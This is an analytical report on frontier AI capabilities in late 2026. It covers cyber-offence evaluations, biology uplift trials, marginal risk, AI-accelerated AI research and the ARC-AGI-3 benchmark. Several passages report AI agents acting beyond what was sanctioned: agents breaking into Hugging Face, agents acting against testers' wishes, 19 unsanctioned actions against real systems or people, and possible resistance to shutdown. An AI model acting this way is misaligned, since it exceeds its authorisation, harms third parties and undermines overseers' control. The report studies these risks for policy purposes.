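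These results bear on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The definition does not mention human-level ability or performance in other fields.

AISI believes its results support a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second condition much better than the first, because Zero Energy was a simulated network with a clear goal and GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges.

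OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which provides some evidence that doesn't come from simulations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the break-in as a useful warning.

More people will probably gain access to these skills. In an evaluation published in July, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stayed at four to seven months, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and June 2027. But AISI cautioned that its finding did not show whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps. Safeguards are also much less useful on open models, because users control the software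 and can try to remove them.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise expects the skill to spread beyond any one model. It notes that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has reported progress with its own system for finding flaws. If attackers and defenders have comparable tools, RUSI expects the advantage to come from what people can still add, such as niche skills or help from an insider.

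### Whether defence keeps up

The same skill that helps an attacker find a software flaw can help the software's owner find it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI could strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate the response. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

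Defenders can rule out a whole class of software errors, instead of repairing one flaw at a time, by proving that the software has a given security property. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. People once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel in this way. Still, a proof covers only the property being proved, and it does not prevent an employee from giving away a password.

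Speed is the main problem for defenders. An attacker needs one weakness and can use it at once, whereas a repair protects only the organisations that install it. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Defenders also have more to lose from an AI agent's mistakes.

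The speed of AI progress adds to this. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate was eight months. If the faster rate held, a company that replaces its old systems every five years would see about 13 doublings between replacements.

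Cyber security therefore comes close to meeting all four conditions. A shortage of skilled labour held back many attackers, access is widening, and attacks do not require whole industries to change how they work. The balance between attack and defence is less certain, but Kapoor and Narayanan, who once expected AI to favour defenders, now think a shift towards attackers is plausible.

### Biology

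In biology, specialised AI models learn from biological data, and *BioTIER* (2026) notes that they can help to design new proteins and organisms. These models are narrow and mainly useful to scientists who know what to ask for and can make and test the result. General-purpose models can explain research papers, plan experiments and suggest why one failed, so the usual worry about them is that they will help beginners do what trained scientists already can.

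The two kinds are not fully separate, because general-purpose models can write software. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from limited published information. To the extent that they can, restricting access to such a tool gives less protection, and a gain in coding is also a gain in biology. AISI also found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

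Researchers measure how much general-purpose models help people by running uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. One of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave 57 beginners biology questions and computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

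In the laboratory the effect was much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

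The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave participants good step-by-step instructions but made mistakes in work that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

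So few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed an important effect of AI on completion. With 6.6% succeeding without AI, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Its result is a good reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into laboratory skill, but it is weak evidence about how much the models of December 2026 can help a beginner.

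The 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable either, because 4.16 is a ratio of accuracy on questions and computer tasks, and 1.4 is a ratio of success at physical tasks. But both, like the four-step example, suggest that AI has helped most with the work people can do at a screen, while a beginner still has to learn to handle cells and equipment.

In a study at Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) examined planning an attack rather than carrying it out. They recruited people with limited knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear science. One group planned with ordinary internet search, a second had the AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

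The experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as instructions from an experienced teacher with a doctorate. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Good instructions add little if people can already find similar ones online or cannot use them to improve the rest of the plan. A test that scores only the model's answers would not detect either of these limits.

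An attacker with a good biological plan must still obtain materials, produce the agent, spread it and avoid arrest. Each of these steps takes physical work, which gives suppliers and police a chance to intervene. On present evidence, biology does not clearly meet the first condition, because planning and knowledge are not the only obstacles.

That may change without any gain in general capability. For example, better guidance from images of an experiment might help beginners with the steps they failed in 2025. Skilled scientists may also get stuck at different steps from beginners, and a trial with beginners cannot measure how much a specialised design model would help an expert. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that several developers added safeguards against weapons misuse to their strongest models as a precaution, before anyone had shown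 that a beginner could succeed with such a model.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In symbols,

marginal risk = R(existing tools and the new system) − R(existing tools)

where R is the expected harm. If a model repeats what any library book explains, its answer may look alarming, but its marginal risk is close to zero.

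The result depends heavily on which existing tool the model is compared with. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with ordinary internet search. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam (a new model) or Kimi K3 (an existing one). Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups.

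The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but only three people scored any points. Two Kimi users averaged 33, and one Beam user got 4. Even if nobody had scored with one model, at least five of the ten people using the other would have had to score for a standard statistical test to find a difference. Nothing in the trial suggests that Beam adds risk, but the trial is too small to rule out a substantial increase.

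Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each of ten successive models raised the risk by 10%, none would seem much riskier than its predecessor, but the risk after the tenth would be about 2.6 times the original. Comparison with existing models helps a regulator decide whether restricting one more model would achieve anything. The regulator needs a baseline without AI to judge whether AI as a whole has made an attack more likely.

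AI tools can add to the risk of cyber attacks without giving attackers new capabilities. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks exploited known weaknesses, and the agency said the tools offered no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But the tools made attackers faster and more persistent, and cut their costs.

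Lower costs alone can greatly increase harm. If one attempt in 50 succeeds and each attempt costs $5,000 in human labour, a criminal with $50,000 can make ten attempts and expect 0.2 successes. At $200 an attempt, the same money pays for 250 attempts and an expected five successes, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

The NCSC's evidence also gives some reassurance. The attacks it had seen were "noisy", and so easy to detect, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. But these attackers were mostly using cheap open models or illegally resold access, so their results do not show what GPT-6.2 Astra could do. After AISI's December result, the NCSC urged every organisation to reconsider its risks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

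In biology, the laboratory trial and Amazon's study suggest that AI increases the risk from beginners modestly or not at all, though the uncertainty is wide. But a biological attack could be far more destructive than most computer intrusions, so even a small rise in its probability could add more expected harm. In cyber security, AI usually adds less harm per attack, but there is now direct evidence that attackers are using it more.

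### Do narrow systems carry these risks?

By contrast, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that general-purpose models carry risks that narrow systems do not, including help towards weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber ability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. They cite the *International AI Safety Report* and another report for this claim, which is a premise of their survey. The survey examines laws and policies, so it does not test the claim.

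A gain in one field can be dangerous without general capability. In weapons development, a narrow protein-design model could give a skilled person an ability that few people have. In cyber security, a program built only to find flaws can be dangerous in the hands of someone who knows how to use them, even if the program cannot plan an attack. The claim that danger requires general capability is more plausible if it means that a narrow system cannot guide a beginner through a whole project.

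The claim is most convincing for resistance to shutdown. To resist deliberately, a system would have to recognise that someone was about to turn it off and find a way to prevent it. A Go program has no access to its off switch, and its training doesn't involve one. General-purpose agents operate computers and have already acted against their testers' wishes. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs.

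People can lose control of very simple software. In 1988, a graduate student released a small self-copying program, the Morris worm, to estimate the size of the internet. A mistake in its code made it spread much faster than he intended, and within hours it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The worm did this without any general ability, but it could not have adapted when people found a way to stop it, whereas a capable agent might.

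Narrow gains could be dangerous even if Schwab and colleagues were entirely right about narrow systems, because a general-purpose model can also improve in a single field. A gain in GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skill, for example, is a narrow gain in the kind of general-purpose system that they worry about.

The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models partly by their "significant generality", so duties attached to that category would not cover a specialised protein model. Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Prohibitions on use usually take effect after someone has misused a system, whereas a capability threshold can apply before that.

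### How narrow is cyber skill?

The threshold argument shows that a system can be dangerous without general capability, but it doesn't establish how many abilities a given harm requires. Breaking into a whole network is a long project that takes several skills, even though hacking may look like a single one. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

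Recovering from mistakes matters especially in long attacks. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and cannot recover from a failure, it finishes all of them only about 3% of the time. If it can recognise a failure and try once more with the same chance, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes about 72% of the time. This makes it a much more dangerous attacker, even though it is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt at a step. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy while its successors always did.

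Irregular's tests fit this explanation. On a set of complete attacks that require planning, adaptation and recovery, average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra was also better at finding individual flaws, so better planning cannot explain the whole improvement.

AISI has drawn a similar conclusion about where cyber skill comes from. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees this skill increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, rather than of training for attacks. If so, cyber skill develops as it would in Epoch's "deep" world, and a regulator could not tell which models to test by asking developers what they trained for.

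Still, this seems to be a limited kind of planning. A network gives quick and clear feedback, because an attempt to gain access either works or fails. Epoch's research tasks gave GPT-6.2 Astra much less such feedback, and it did far worse on them. A model may therefore need to plan well only where it can check its progress, which is also where developers find it easiest to train.

AISI could test how much planning matters by giving GPT-5.6 Sol an expert's plan for Zero Energy and leaving the model to carry it out. If the model succeeded, that would show it had lacked only a plan, which a criminal with enough expertise could already have supplied.

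## What if the narrow skill is AI research itself?

Hacking skill can do harm directly. Skill at AI research matters mainly because of the models people could build with it. If AI became very good at this one kind of work, a narrow gain could lead to general capability, and regulators who had waited for evidence of broad ability might then have little time to respond. The argument runs as follows:

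- AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments with measurable results.
- Models are strongest at exactly this kind of work.
- So AI can make research as a whole go faster.
- Faster research produces models that are better at everything, including research.
- Progress in one narrow skill could therefore produce general capability, perhaps quickly.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which AI agents automate research and compress many years of progress into months. There is already good evidence that AI speeds up coding and experiments. It is less clear how much this speeds up research as a whole, and less clear still that the resulting AI systems would be better at everything.

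### Faster work on one task

Much AI research produces numbers that a program can check. For example, a researcher may try to make a training script run faster, and a timer shows whether the change worked.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with a task of this kind. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model extra training for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

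Without random assignment, the best researchers might choose the newest model, and their skill would make it look more useful than it is. Giving everyone the same task also stops people from saving harder work for the better model, a practice that makes OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks difficult to interpret.

The pilot supports the claim that models are good at measurable research work, but it covered only one task, and METR had already decided that a faster script was worth having. It measured active human time, so the result may not reflect how long the whole job took. It also compared two models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

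It has become hard to compare developers' work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. METR began a second trial that August but came to distrust its data because developers increasingly refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If AI helped those developers most, the trial would underestimate its benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Comparing two models at least avoids the refusals, since nobody has to work without AI.

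Newer models are even better at checkable research tasks. In September 2026, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on these tasks, based mainly on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But AI can speed up research without fully automating it, and METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) criticised the company's argument for missing the possibility that this acceleration could be substantial.

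### The work that doesn't speed up

A researcher who writes code ten times faster will not necessarily produce better models ten times faster. In an invented example, AI speeds up 60% of research time tenfold and leaves the other 40% unchanged. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 units, so the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if the AI did its share instantly, research would go only 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster. When the AI is ten times faster at its share, the unchanged work takes up 87% of the time, so further gains in coding add little speed. If the AI became 20 times faster, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2.2 to 2.3. Halving the time everything else takes instead would raise it to 3.8.

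Waiting for training runs is one part of that slower work. A team can shorten the wait by running several experiments at once or by testing ideas on small models first. But parallel experiments need more chips, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The ceiling would therefore rise or fall with the supply of computing power, which depends partly on revenue. Todd found that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold by spring 2026.

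Choosing a research direction is harder to speed up with chips. Someone who picks the wrong question can waste months on well-written code and well-run experiments. AI would speed up research more if it helped people choose better questions, but there is little sign of this so far. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and designing an evaluation takes much the same judgment as choosing a research direction.

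The ceiling of 2.5 also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. If researchers can replace some slow thinking with many quick tests, research could speed up by more than 2.5 times. But the extra experiments are probably ones researchers used to consider less promising, so running five times as many would probably lead to fewer than five times as many discoveries.

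### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best public evidence on whether research as a whole has sped up. It measures how fast the company's models improve, rather than how fast its staff finish tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked to try those models nor was offered the chance.

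Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is a judgment based partly on evidence that isn't public.

The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

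When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public data therefore make some acceleration likely, but they don't establish that it is twofold.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, the speedup from AI would be about 1.2-fold if the overall acceleration were 1.3-fold, and about 2.1-fold if it were threefold.

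METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it could not rule out every other cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Their arrival is unlikely to explain METR's result, because they first appeared in September 2024 and METR's comparison period already includes more than a year of them. A later change in training methods could still be responsible.

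Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. That reason is plausible, but METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence might not settle the matter anyway, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

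There are still reasons to take that judgment seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming an earlier view. METR also found that Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

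### How much faster are the researchers?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers if overall progress has doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra bases her calculation on the idea that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. Suppose that in a normal year better methods and extra computing power each contribute one unit of progress. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, doubling total progress to four units a year would require methods to contribute three units instead of one. Cotra estimates that methods would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of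 the acceleration.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate for today to roughly tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

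Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR considered the polls very loose evidence and Cotra's result depends heavily on the square root. If experimental compute were twice as important as labour, the same reasoning would require between 8 and 27 times as much labour.

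METR had already warned in its May review that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question wording. People also struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. Counting lines of code is no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

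A company may get only a twofold gain even when each researcher gets a 12-fold gain. For example, if AI made 60% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about 2.2 times faster.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), lists as a main finding that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report also finds that AI has begun to automate parts of the research but that people remain involved.

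The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

AI's part in coding rose from 44% to 91% within five months, but Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its research as a whole. This could mean that writing code was no longer the bottleneck, or that the effect had not yet had time to appear.

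The 88% figure is less informative, because work that still needs a person can be much faster with AI. If AI turned a three-hour code change into 20 minutes of guidance, the change would count towards the 88% even though the person was nine times faster. The figure shows that people remain part of the process, and so could become its bottleneck, but it doesn't measure how much of their time the process takes.

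The two companies may really differ, since they have different models, staff and ways of working. But the gap could be smaller than it seems, because an acceleration of 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising at Anthropic, might not count as significant at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's finding is also less independent, because the company was reporting on itself. An outside group assessed Anthropic, but it could not publish most of its best evidence.

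In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The News International defines this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. His claim and the October finding could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be needed just to keep up the old pace. He also spoke after Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, so AI may have contributed more to the latest of them.

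Frequent launches are poor evidence of faster progress, because a company can release the same improvement in one large step or four small ones. Computing power could also explain part of the gains, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A chief executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured rate, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much AI had sped up the work.

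### Would the models be better at everything?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work. The best evidence of faster research therefore shows faster progress in roughly the areas where models were already strongest. Perhaps AI is helping Anthropic build models that are better at coding and mathematics, which then help build others with the same strengths, so that the gain compounds but stays narrow.

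If a single ability drives success at many tasks, as in Epoch's "deep" world, the gains would spread to other fields by themselves. In a "contingent" world, they would spread only if somebody directed the faster research at those fields. Automation could make that easier, because a company whose researchers no longer spend most of their time on code could have them build training tasks for law or medicine. They would still need a way to grade the answers, and faster coding does not provide one where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

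Faster AI research can lead to general capability even if gains in one skill don't automatically carry over to others, but it would take longer. Regulators could act in the time between a jump in coding ability and a jump in legal or scientific judgment. Nobody has yet measured how long that would be.

### Continued acceleration or a new steady pace?

A doubled rate of progress could be the start of a runaway process or a new steady pace, depending on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems become harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. If each further improvement of the same size also takes 25% more work than the last, new models arrive at constant intervals. If it takes only 10% more work, each interval is 12% shorter than the last, and a six-month interval shrinks to just over three months after five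 generations. If it takes 40% more, the interval grows to more than ten months over the same five generations, even though AI speeds up research more with each one.

People who expect acceleration to continue can point out that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent it over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme projection by Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell which ones METR examined.

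One reason to expect progress to level off is that part of the recent gain may have been a single jump. The public models' scores alone could fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with progress at about the same rate before and after. Scores for unreleased models make that explanation less likely, because they show that progress stayed fast after the jump. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a faster trend. The data fitted quite well with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, though dprkay cautions that the margins of error are large and the pattern might be noise.

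Some of the resources behind the acceleration also cannot keep doubling. dprkay notes that an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was spending $7,500 a day on it by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Five more doublings would bring that to $240,000 a day. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the listed price, as the post suggests it might be, few companies could pay that for many researchers. Companies also cannot train new experts quickly, and reinforcement learning may already use too much of the computing power for training for its share to double again.

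Another year of scores would separate these possibilities fairly well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an index had been rising by 15 points a year. With a single jump of ten points, it would rise by 25 points in the first year and 15 in the second. If the pace had doubled for good, it would rise by 30 points in both years, and if progress kept accelerating, it would rise by 30 and then considerably more. Evaluators would also need the scores of unreleased models, or they might mistake a gap between public launches for a slowdown. They would need some tests that developers had not seen, too, since both benchmark designers and developers react to the latest scores.

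The time and computing power needed for each improvement would give an earlier signal. If each similar gain takes more experiments and computing power than the last, and AI does not reduce the work by as much, progress will level off. If the time and computing power needed keep falling, acceleration is likely to continue. At Google DeepMind, 88% of code changes need human help. If that share fell sharply and research still did not speed up, the bottleneck would have to be somewhere other than coding.

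A developer could look for the bottleneck directly by extending METR's pilot from one task to real projects. It could randomly assign teams its newest model or an older one, and separately randomize which teams get extra computing power. After several months, reviewers who did not know what resources each team had would judge the teams' discoveries. If only extra computing power made a difference, better models would do little to speed up research until the company bought more chips. If teams with the newest model also chose better questions, AI would have begun to speed up the part of research that has so far depended most on people.

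## What evidence would show general capability and its effects?

If faster AI research produces models with general capability, the first evidence should come from tests on tasks that are new to the models. Changes in workplaces and the economy take longer to appear and are harder to trace to AI.

### Learning as the measure

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two people play chess equally well, but one took 50 games to reach that level and the other took 5,000, the first is the better learner. By this standard, the Go programs were very skilled but not very intelligent, since they needed millions of games of practice.

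Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this ability with 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so knowledge learned from internet text should give a player little advantage.

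Each level of a game gets a score of

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful human player took and a is the number the model took. The score has a cap slightly above human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. At five times as many it gets 4%, and the testers stop it there. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last carries 5/15.

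The same score can therefore mean either that a model failed to learn part of the game or that it learned all of it slowly. A model that plays the first three of the five levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%, and so does one that finishes all five but needs 58% more actions than a person.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Each game opens with a deliberately easy tutorial level, and finishing only that level at human pace would earn 6.7%, so the models were struggling almost from the start. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July.

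In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79%, according to another November post by Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

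ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but the designers considered a game for inclusion if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the testers' logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The best models are now better than ordinary people at learning these games. GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

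### What the gap between setups means

The two setups differ in what information the model retains. OpenAI investigated in July because GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly at puzzle games even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. It found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves.

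GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a shared setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

These settings contain no hints about the games, unlike software written with the games in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that custom software from researchers raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy for some games, and it didn't help in others. General memory settings help in every game, and human players don't have to forget their plans after each move, so the adapted score fairly measures whether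 GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

GPT-6 Astra's detailed results also suggest that memory accounts for most of the gap. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but never fell below 96.7% on the adapted setup, even with reasoning set to "none".

The standard score still measures how well a model works when it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to work under these conditions. If GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points when it has to rely on its own notes, that is a reason to doubt that it can handle projects too long to fit in its memory.

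Even the ranking of models depends on the setup. Fable 5.2 leads by nearly nine points on the standard setup, but in ARC Prize's general results table, which does not state the setup, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. A rule that applied to "the most general model" by this measure would apply to a different company depending on how the testers handled memory.

### General learning or practice at puzzles?

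A high score could also come from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* says this probably happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which use coloured-grid puzzles like those Mitchell's group tested. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6, which are the codes in the ARC files, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, leaving the model little to learn during the test.

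The designers responded by making the private games unlike the public ones. At launch, ARC-AGI-3 was therefore close to the unusual benchmark that Epoch AI had proposed to distinguish one deep general ability from many separate abilities, but it became less unusual the longer developers knew about it.

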